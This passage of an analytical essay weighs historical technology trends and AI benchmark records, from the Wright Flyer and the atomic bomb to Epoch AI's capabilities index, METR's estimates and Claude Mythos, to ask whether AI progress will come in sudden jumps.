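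The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aeroplanes could finally fly far enough, not because they had suddenly become faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one jump in airspeed worth more than ten years of progress between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, so if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. Aeroplanes became faster over the next 16 years, but none could fly the 1,600 miles nonstop until 1919, so the Atlantic record reflected all of that improvement at once.

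The intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The previous record for delivering a weapon across the ocean was 288 knots, so the record would have jumped however gradually engineers improved rockets. Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds therefore has good historical examples. But Grace notes that someone who watched rocket speeds climbing faster than plane speeds could have predicted the jump.

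The 1919 flight also gave Alcock and Brown only a short lead, because they had competitors. The Daily Mail had offered a large cash prize for the crossing, and several teams were preparing to attempt it. If Alcock and Brown had crashed, someone else would probably have succeeded soon afterwards. Even with this competition, their flight was about four times as fast as the liners' speed record.

### Jumps in things people cared less about

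The survey can't directly show whether crowded fields are less prone to sudden jumps, because AI Impacts didn't measure how many people were working on each problem. Grace leaves the question open. AI Impacts did sort its trends by how closely each one measured what people wanted from the technology. This is the nearest substitute for the number of people working on a problem, since people probably search harder for improvements they care about.

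| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more, per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 4.6 | 81% |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| A product's overall performance | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Everything else | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

Jumps were about 14 times as common in product features as in overall performance, and none of the six performance trends had a jump of a century or more of progress. Christiano would predict this pattern. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because there are very few performance trends, and several of the feature trends track the same tall buildings or similar warships, so one event can count more than once.

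Two of the ten events that clearly beat their trends by a century or more look like extravagances. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its cargo holds were never full and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile. But it was inaccurate and its payload was small, and the Germans wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

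The transatlantic telegraph is a better example of a valuable advance that few people were pursuing. One businessman, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable, put in much of his own money and kept raising more after the early failures. For a 140-character message, the gain in speed from the 1858 cable equaled more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. It stopped working after about a month, and the next working cable took another eight years, mostly because Field couldn't find enough support.

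Sudden jumps in size are also easy to produce because a rich backer can pay for something larger without a new idea. Trends in the size of objects had more than five jumps each, compared with about two for all trends. AI developers can also increase size by spending more on training. One commenter on the essay about 50 technologies estimated that a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have cost about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Such a project would have been an enormous event, but AI Impacts' method would not have counted it as a jump. Computing power for the largest training runs was growing so fast at the time that the ten-thousandfold difference amounted to slightly less than four years of progress.

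### The Wright Flyer

The Wright brothers are a standard example of outsiders who beat a much better funded rival. Orville estimated that inventing the aeroplane cost about $1,000, according to the National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville*. The US War Department had paid Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 for a flying machine, which fell into the Potomac River the same month the Wrights flew.

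With so few serious competitors, the Wrights stayed ahead for years. Their longest flight in December 1903 covered 852 feet, and nobody in Europe flew a powered aeroplane until 1906, when Alberto Santos-Dumont managed about 720 feet near Paris. Secrecy explains only part of the lead. A French magazine published full details of the Wrights' control system in January 1906, but French designers didn't see why steering by tilting the wings was so important, and kept trying to build aeroplanes that would balance by themselves. When Wilbur demonstrated controlled turns in France in August 1908, two and a half years after those details were published, the aviator Léon Delagrange said, "We are beaten." Copying an invention is usually easier than making it, but rivals first have to recognise which parts are important.

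The Wrights' first aeroplane was nevertheless a small practical advance, since it was hardly faster than an ocean liner and could barely cross a field. Aviation became useful after 1908, as manufacturers and governments entered the business. The winner of the main annual air race averaged 47 miles per hour in 1909 and 125 in 1913, a rise of about 28% a year. No airspeed record in this period jumped ahead by ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. So aviation progressed smoothly and very fast once many groups were working on it.

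Even in this neglected field, specialists had some warning. The engineer Octave Chanute, who lectured in Europe on the Wrights' gliders, wrote in August 1903 that it would soon be safe to add a motor and propeller. The Wrights flew 69 days after an October editorial in The New York Times said that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

The small number of people working on aeroplanes thus explains the length of the Wrights' lead, and perhaps most of the public's surprise. There was hardly any jump in performance to explain. Christiano told Yudkowsky that so few people were working on aeroplanes because the early ones had to improve so much before they mattered. This seems right about the Wrights, but it offers no reassurance about a technology whose first working version is already powerful.

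### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb brought a sudden jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to roughly twice its power, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

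Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, explains most of this by physics. Nuclear reactions typically release about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and no fuel falls between the two. A new technology can still use a powerful energy source inefficiently at first. The first jet cars to beat ordinary cars, for example, weren't much faster. But a nuclear explosion requires a critical mass of material. Grace concludes that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on them every year, they would have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones.

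Gwern objected in the comments that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made from low-grade plutonium can "fizzle", and the United States later built a weak weapon, the Davy Crockett, with the force of about ten tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that even this weapon was very powerful for its weight. They added that weak bombs matter here only if they are easier to make than strong ones, since a weak bomb that costs as much as a strong one would not let anyone start earlier. Grace's explanation is probably still right, but Gwern's examples show that cost and military demand partly explain the gap.

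The Manhattan Project's large budget and workforce did not make the atomic bomb a smaller step. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts its cost at $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate, and its spending in the peak year at 0.4% of American output. The money paid for several ways of producing bomb material at once, which brought the bomb sooner.

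The spending also made the lead longer, because rivals could not quickly build factories on the same scale. About 90% of the cost went on building factories and producing the nuclear material. Knowing how to make a bomb was not enough for Britain to build one quickly. It started a bomb project before the United States did, and its scientists worked on the American one, but it didn't test its own bomb until 1952.

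Whether the atomic bomb came from a crowded field depends on how the field is defined. Few people worked on nuclear physics before the war, and most physicists did not think a nuclear weapon plausible until about 1939, so nobody had decades to fund weak prototypes. But munitions were among the world's biggest industries, and in the September conversation with colleagues, Christiano put the bomb project at only a couple of per cent of munitions spending. He defines a field by its task, and by that definition the bomb was a sudden breakthrough in a very crowded field.

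Christiano can reply that the atomic bomb did not suddenly make explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts estimated that making one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,500 per ton. With the cost of the whole project included, the bombs built by then cost about $111,000 per ton. The group's *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smooth on the measures people care about most, because people look hardest for ways to improve those measures and find many small ones.

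This defence is weaker than it first appears. The TNT figures cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb or, more importantly, the cost of delivery. One aeroplane with an atomic bomb could destroy a city that would otherwise have taken hundreds. Grace also suggests that the costs came out so similar because the United States was at war and willing to pay for speed. It may have kept spending to get the bomb sooner until the bomb was no better value than ordinary weapons. If so, the extra spending hid the jump by keeping the trend in cost smooth.

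Progress after 1945 was also far faster than before. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that by 1960 the best weapons were about 5 million times as powerful as TNT, another thousandfold gain in 15 years. Grace adds that Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and nuclear technology is about the chain reaction in a single pile of uranium. The jump in explosive power is therefore not evidence that AI would undergo runaway self-improvement. It does show that a discovery made outside a large, valuable industry can overtake it.

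### When the money arrives all at once

The Manhattan Project was funded because of a war, so it also comes close to the experiment that would best separate the effect of having many researchers from the effect of the kind of field that attracts them. Stine compares it with two other American programmes that grew quickly for outside reasons. Apollo, which answered Soviet successes in space, also peaked at 0.4% of national output and cost $98 billion over 14 years, in 2008 dollars. Federal energy research after the oil shock of 1973 peaked at 0.1% and cost $118 billion over 35 years.

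The results were very different. The Manhattan Project made an enormous advance in secret, whereas the world knew about Apollo's plan to land on the Moon eight years in advance. Most observers consider the energy research less successful. Stine attributes this partly to its conflicting goals and partly to the need for products that could compete in a market. The government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing, and it cared much less about price.

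Three programmes are too few to support strong conclusions, but they are useful because few of the fields in AI Impacts' survey grew nearly as fast as AI. The programmes provide no evidence that sudden funding makes progress smoother, and Christiano had a similar worry about money that arrives all at once. Rapid spending seems to have sped up whatever kind of progress the technology allowed.

### A theory that may have kept people away

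Of the ten jumps, the 1987 superconductor best shows how scientists choose what to look for. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and for decades researchers slowly found others that worked at higher temperatures. A theory published in 1957 explained the effect and won a Nobel Prize, and physicists understood it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

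In 1986, researchers found a superconductor that worked at around the highest temperature then thought possible. It was a ceramic, a surprising material for a superconductor, and Grace regards the discovery as more remarkable for theory than for temperature. It set off a rush to test similar materials, and the following year one of them superconducted above 90 kelvin. That jump equaled 140 years of progress at the previous rate, and the yearly rate of progress rose about 14-fold.

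The biggest jump therefore came after many researchers had joined the field, although it came within about a year of a weaker version that they all knew about. The accepted theory may also have discouraged people from looking in the right place earlier. If so, a field with many capable researchers can still leave an important area almost unsearched.

The superconductors also fit a wider pattern in AI Impacts' 38 trends. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of them, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is often the first sign of a steeper trend, and people who treat it as a one-off will underestimate later progress.

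### When a science becomes very large

Citation studies suggest that scientists may overlook new ideas more often as their field grows. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, a growing share of its citations goes to papers that are already highly cited, and new papers are less likely to become highly cited themselves. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist with more than 50 years in the subject, describes their conclusion as a field becoming "ossified", with progress growing more slowly than the amount of research.

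Chu and Evans proposed two reasons. Readers with too much to read make sense of a new paper by relating it to work they already know, so they can easily ignore papers that don't fit. New ideas also compete with so many others that none holds people's attention long enough to spread gradually. The second reason directly conflicts with Christiano's argument, which depends on people in big fields noticing a promising method while it is still weak.

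However, citations don't measure what a technology can do. A field can cite the same ten papers for 20 years and still build better machines every year, perhaps because those papers are right. AI laboratories also test methods on shared tasks, and a company can adopt a method that works even if it isn't well known. Chu and Evans's result is therefore better evidence about ideas that don't work well yet. The fields they studied also grew much more slowly than AI. The immunologist puts the increase in papers in most disciplines at about 16-fold over 50 years, or less than 6% a year.

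Other studies try to measure whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. To calculate the usual score, they count the later papers that cite the new paper but none of its sources, subtract the number that cite both, and divide by the total number that cite either. Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, four cite both it and its sources, and ten cite only the sources. The score is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1. A score of 1 means that all the later papers cite only the new paper, and a score of −1 means that they all cite both.

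Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied this score to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They reported in 2019 that small teams tended to disrupt earlier work, while large teams tended to develop it. The finding is about teams, and a crowded field can consist of many small ones. But if a few very large teams receive most of the money in AI, the number of researchers may overstate how much of the field's work is aimed at finding something new. The cause of the pattern is also unclear. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* leaves open whether a team's size affects how ready it is to enter a field at each stage of the field's development, or how likely it is to succeed after entering.

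Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the same kind of score to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In 2023 they reported that the average paper's score had fallen by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so much of the decline in the average could come from the growing number of ordinary papers. If so, the extra researchers added many small improvements but few additional large ones.

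The size of the decline is in doubt. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anybody cites it, because it has no recorded sources for later papers to cite. Such records are often database errors and are more common among old papers. Suppose papers with references average zero every year. If 10% of an early year's papers lack references, that year's average is 0.1. If only 1% of a later year's papers lack them, its average is 0.01, which looks like a 90% decline even though science hasn't changed. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after excluding these papers.

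Longer reference lists cause a separate problem. If three of the six papers in the earlier example had also cited one of the older works, the score would have fallen from 0.1 to −0.2 with no change in what the new paper contributed. The decline may well be real, but its size is a poor measure of how much harder breakthroughs have become.

There is some evidence that AI research has narrowed. A 2020 analysis of AI preprints by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in recent years. Papers involving private companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and had more influence. This fits the worry that researchers are all pursuing the same ideas, but we would also expect a field that has found a good method to concentrate on it for a while. Comparisons of wording provide even weaker evidence.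 *The continuing evolution of publishing in the biological sciences* found that the similarity between successive years' abstracts had grown by about 0.2% a year. Some of that increase could be because averages over more papers vary less from year to year.

### Found early or missed

The histories of technology and the citation studies may both be right about the same fields, even though they seem to conflict. A large field could have few jumps because people find good ideas early and improve them gradually, as Christiano expects, or because people concentrate on established work and miss new ideas. In the second case, the missed ideas would accumulate until something drew attention to them, making surprises rarer but larger.

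Suppose that ideas outside the mainstream would improve performance by 10% a year if a field adopted them as they appeared. Over 20 years, that field would make 20 small improvements. A field that ignored the ideas for 20 years and then adopted them all at once would improve about 6.7-fold in a single step. Until then, its progress on the established method might look just as smooth as the first field's.

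Of the nine clear jumps of at least ten years that Grace dates to after 1900, seven had happened by 1960, even though the world did far more research after 1960 than before. This timing fits both explanations, since larger fields may have found their ideas earlier or missed more of them. It could also be luck, because if each jump were equally likely to fall before or after 1960, seven or more of the nine would fall in the first period about 9% of the time.

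AI Impacts' method may also overlook the second kind of field, because it subtracts the time since the last advance. If a field makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend in one step, the survey records no jump. This is sensible for asking whether an advance came early, but the people who had to deal with the sudden catch-up would have faced a century's worth of change at once.

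Which explanation fits a particular field probably depends on how early its new ideas show promising results. People can recognise an aeroplane even if it flies badly, and once a ceramic superconducts at 30 kelvin, every laboratory knows where to look next. A large field is good at following up such signs, at least if its members understand them. It has much less of an advantage when an idea gives no impressive result until it is nearly complete, because researchers then have better reason to spend their time on established work.

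## Evidence from records of AI performance and efficiency

AI researchers have published test scores for decades, while their field grew from a small academic specialty into a huge industry. These scores should therefore give some idea of whether progress became smoother as funding increased. In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated two early cases in detail, DeepMind's Go programs and EfficientZero.

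### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go programs had been improving steadily for decades before DeepMind entered the field. In the September conversation recorded by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano put the rate at about one stone a year since 1980. (A stone is a unit of handicap, an extra piece that the weaker player starts with on the board.) By 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs. Christiano estimated that the first AlphaGo, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger than those programs, and that one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. That is close to the old trend, and he thought programs had beaten the best humans only slightly ahead of schedule.

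The jump came afterwards, because DeepMind kept improving the system. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, gained about eight more stones. Christiano measured the jump in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was some 3,200 points above the 2012 system. At the earlier rate, that is 16 years of progress in about five years, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware and a bit more because self-play games exaggerate differences at the top. This left seven to nine years, but his overall best guess was about ten, up from five or six at the start of the discussion.

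Ten years is just enough for a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit and suspected that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. He considered going from strong amateur to top professional in four years a huge leap, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 had been as strong as their ranks suggested, except perhaps under narrow conditions such as timed matches. Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. That was before AlphaGo, so the trend, at least, was not chosen in hindsight. The 3,200-point gap is less certain, and each 10% error in it changes the answer by 1.6 years.

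Christiano attributed the jump to low investment in Go, and even the first AlphaGo took much more engineering work than any earlier Go program. Chess is a rough comparison, since programmers had put far more effort into it. Yudkowsky guessed that the chess graph would also show a jump when DeepMind's methods arrived, but he couldn't remember anyone describing a surprise there. AI Impacts found a jump of a bit over five years in chess ratings, about half the size of the one in Go. Christiano would predict this difference, but two board games are weak evidence about an industry.

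DeepMind's lead also lasted much less than ten years. It described its self-taught Go program in October 2017, and by May 2018 Facebook had used the same method to build and release a program that won all 14 of its games against top professionals. Rivals had needed decades to reach amateur strength, but another large company could reproduce DeepMind's method within months of its publication.

Christiano told Yudkowsky that if AI got better at improving AI in the way AlphaZero got better at Go, takeoff would be extremely fast. But he didn't expect such a valuable task to be as neglected as Go had been.

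### EfficientZero

EfficientZero, a 2021 program that plays Atari games, improved sample efficiency, meaning it needed less experience to reach a given score. Christiano estimated the gain at about fourfold and placed it in a sequence of yearly gains of roughly fourfold, twofold and fourfold.

On those figures, the jump was small. The first two gains multiply to eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate a fourfold gain takes 16 months, and EfficientZero's came in 12, so it would have been about four months ahead of the trend. But two years of data are too few to establish a trend. If the normal rate was twofold a year, EfficientZero was a year ahead. In either case, its developers had almost no lead, because DeepMind had done similar work.

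Because so few people worked in this area, Christiano's view allowed for a much bigger jump than the one that happened, and the case is little evidence for either side.

### One large change in the record of efficiency

The best efficiency records are for language models. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The improvement fitted a steady exponential trend. Gundlach and colleagues then tried to reproduce the total by combining the gains from individual changes, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain.

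| Change | Gain at 2023 training budgets | Share of the gain they could explain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes together | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The missing factor of about 6.5 could come from better training data, errors in the extrapolation, or many small ideas that the researchers didn't study. Even if small ideas accounted for all of it, the Transformer's share would fall only to about 59%. The missing factor may also be smaller than 6.5. One critic, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, argued that the 22,000-fold figure could be about ten times too high because well-funded developers tended to use both the newest algorithms and the most computing power.

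The Transformer's advantage seems to have grown with training budgets, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77-fold at the budgets of 2017. Other researchers' estimates for around that scale range from 20-fold to 60-fold. A well-funded team that switched in 2017 therefore got a large part of the benefit at once, which was a much more abrupt change than the eightfold gain in the smallest experiments implies.

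The 77-fold gain equals a different number of years of progress depending on the baseline. The efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain averaged about 2.1-fold a year over the whole period, and at that rate a 77-fold gain equals about six years of progress. However, the Transformer itself accounted for most of that average. The other gains multiply to only about 9.5-fold in 11 years, or 1.23-fold a year, and at that rate a 77-fold gain equals about 21 years.

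Test scores improved much less dramatically. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer raised the best score on a standard English-to-German translation test by about two points, from a little over 26 to 28.4. For very small models, all the new algorithms since 2012 would have provided about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law (the doubling of chip density about every two years) would provide in a decade.

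Language modelling was still a small field in 2017, so the Transformer is poor evidence about what happens in a crowded one.

### A step and a bend in the capabilities index

Single tests are a poor guide to long-run progress because models go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. (Anthropic is an AI company and one of OpenAI's main rivals.)

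Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to this index and to three other measures, then checked how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the data best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

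On this description, reasoning models brought both a jump in level and a steeper slope. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. In September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the fitted line for reasoning models was at about 137.3 and the line for the others at about 132.6. The jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the gap between the new line and a continuation of the old one had grown to about 18 points, or nearly three years of progress at the old rate. About a quarter of that gap came from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope.

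The step would have been hard to recognise at the time. The best of the first reasoning models scored 136.6, within the range of roughly 127 to 138 expected for an ordinary record-setting model that month under Epoch AI's fitted trend. Someone who saw only that score could reasonably have attributed it to strong progress with the old method.

The data also don't prove that there was a step. On individual measures, several smooth upward curves predicted the results about as well as a step did, so progress may have accelerated gradually. Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within a few months of each other: they used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power to answer each question, and trained them to write out their reasoning.

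The acceleration also appeared in only three of the four measures. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. The WeirdML result is limited by having only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. But if it holds up, the index partly reflects which skills developers chose to train.

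Progress since then has been less regular than the straight line suggests. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, almost exactly on the trend. No model in Epoch AI's data beat it for the rest of the summer, and by the start of September the record was nearly three points below the line. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, about six points above the line, or five months ahead of it. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry) describes a change in the statistics behind the index, so the new score may not be exactly comparable with the old trend. Even so, a record that stays flat for a few months and then jumps can average out to a smooth line.

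### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. An updated estimate based on models from 2024 and 2025 put the doubling time at around three and a half months, which means growth of roughly tenfold a year.

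On a logarithmic scale, the new slope is twice the old one, a change similar to the bend in Epoch AI's index. Time horizons are one of the three measures in which Epoch AI found an acceleration, so this result doesn't independently confirm that finding. Time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks.

Whether a model looks like a jump can depend on the required success rate. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 50% horizon was much longer than any earlier model's, although with very wide error bars. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly shorter than the 32 minutes of an OpenAI model from the same month. Opus 4.5 had improved at long tasks without becoming more reliable at short ones, so a company that needs work done correctly 80% of the time would have seen no progress.

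Time horizons have also become harder to measure. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, METR's older set of tasks is mostly saturated at the 50% level, because the best models complete too many of the longest tasks for the estimate to be reliable. A jump in ability beyond what these tasks can measure could easily go unnoticed until somebody writes harder ones.

### Claude Mythos and computer security

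In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but held it back from general release because it was so good at attacking software. Some people thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though with a wide 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

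OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later and was about three months ahead of the trend. If both estimates are right, OpenAI was behind by about three and a half months of normal progress. A lead of that size is substantial in computer security, where a few months of exclusive access could be very useful to an attacker, but it is tiny compared with the American lead in nuclear weapons.

Several people at first missed the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The difference became clear only when researchers tested the later version on harder problems.

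Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI found it much harder to say whether Mythos Preview was also a big advance at finding weaknesses. The number of serious weaknesses recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so many more searches were taking place. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same spending.

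Mythos Preview added little when it was run on curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose code had already been searched well. The maintainers had reportedly checked the code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and reported four others that turned out not to be real.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. One of its results shows how an all-or-nothing measure can exaggerate a step. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a long simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A graph of completed attacks would show a jump from zero, even if each earlier model had got a little further than the last. Epoch AI left this result out of its index because the institute hadn't published how far the model got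 on average.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Claude Mythos fits the trend given its larger size and the time since earlier models. On this account, the real break was that Anthropic could make models bigger again. If so, the jump came more from money than from a hidden insight, as did several historical jumps in the sizes of ships and buildings. Having many researchers looking for clever ideas does little to prevent that kind of jump, though rivals with similar budgets can copy it.

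### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, based on the models Anthropic had released, one could defend the view that Mythos was a one-time jump, after which progress returned to its old rate. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make this view much less plausible, because they show progress continuing at a faster rate. People inside and outside the company could therefore disagree about whether that year's gains were a one-time jump or a change in the rate of progress.

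METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the internal scores available. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, making about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

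The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

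METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The trend has steepened without a sudden jump, which is roughly what Christiano expected. In 2021 he said that AI would get steadily better at making further AI progress, and that people could measure this as it happened. Yudkowsky expected AI to contribute very little until it suddenly contributed a great deal. His account doesn't predict a middle stage like this one, where speed has doubled and human researchers are still in charge, but it doesn't rule one out either.

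The same result could also count against the crowded-field argument. Most companies can hire from the same pool of human researchers, but only Anthropic can use its unreleased models. If a company progresses at 1.9 times the old rate while the field progresses at 1.4 times, then each year it gains on the field by an amount of progress that used to take six months. Having many rivals would then no longer guarantee that a company's lead stays short. The figures are too uncertain to show that this is happening, and METR includes flaws in the tests among its explanations for the difference.

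### How averages hide jumps and create bends

In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether that measure would capture the change in quality that many people had noticed. Christiano wanted to talk about a specific application instead, and said people should have expected a lot of progress because GPT-3 had cost about a hundred times more than GPT-2.

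A large change in one important skill can have little effect on a broad index. Suppose an index averages ten equally weighted areas, and a new model is seven months ahead of the trend in security but on trend in the other nine. The index would show a lead of about three weeks. Some evidence supports this. Claude Fable 5, from the same model family as Mythos, was within half a point of the trend on Epoch AI's general index.

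A single test can err in the other direction, making steady progress look sudden. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI assumes that the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve as a model's ability rises relative to the question's difficulty. On a typical question, that chance is about 12% when ability is two units below difficulty and about 88% when it is two units above. If ability rises by one unit a year, the score on a test of many typical questions of similar difficulty would rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. Going from 2% to 50% would take four years, with nearly half of the gain in the last year.

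The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. For example, if one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with the other 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

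This matters because Christiano preferred economic measures to test scores. Revenue is harder to manipulate than a test, and it shows whether anyone finds the technology useful. But a forecaster who extrapolated total revenue would have missed the acceleration, which could have been predicted by extrapolating each company's revenue separately. Christiano's advice to follow several trends works well here because the faster trend was already visible.

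### Whether jumps have shrunk as spending grew

In 2021, Christiano thought progress in machine learning was already becoming smoother. He said new ideas increasingly improved performance only as much as a modest increase in model size would, and big surprises were becoming rarer. Spending on AI has since risen enormously, so the main cases offer a rough test of his view.

| Case | What the measure tracks | Distance ahead of the earlier trend |
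|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Strength at Go | About 10 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | Efficiency of training | About 6 to 21 years |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | Experience needed to learn Atari games | About 4 months to a year |
| First reasoning models, 2024 | General capabilities index | About 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Index of security skills | About 7 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | General capabilities index | About 5 months |

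The two largest jumps came first, when AI was a much smaller field, and no jump since 2021 has been nearly as large. Christiano predicted this pattern, but it only weakly supports his view, because people chose these cases for being striking, and the cases differ in much more than spending. Broad indexes, which smooth out jumps, didn't exist for the earlier cases. EfficientZero also doesn't fit the pattern, because it was a small jump even though it came from a neglected area.

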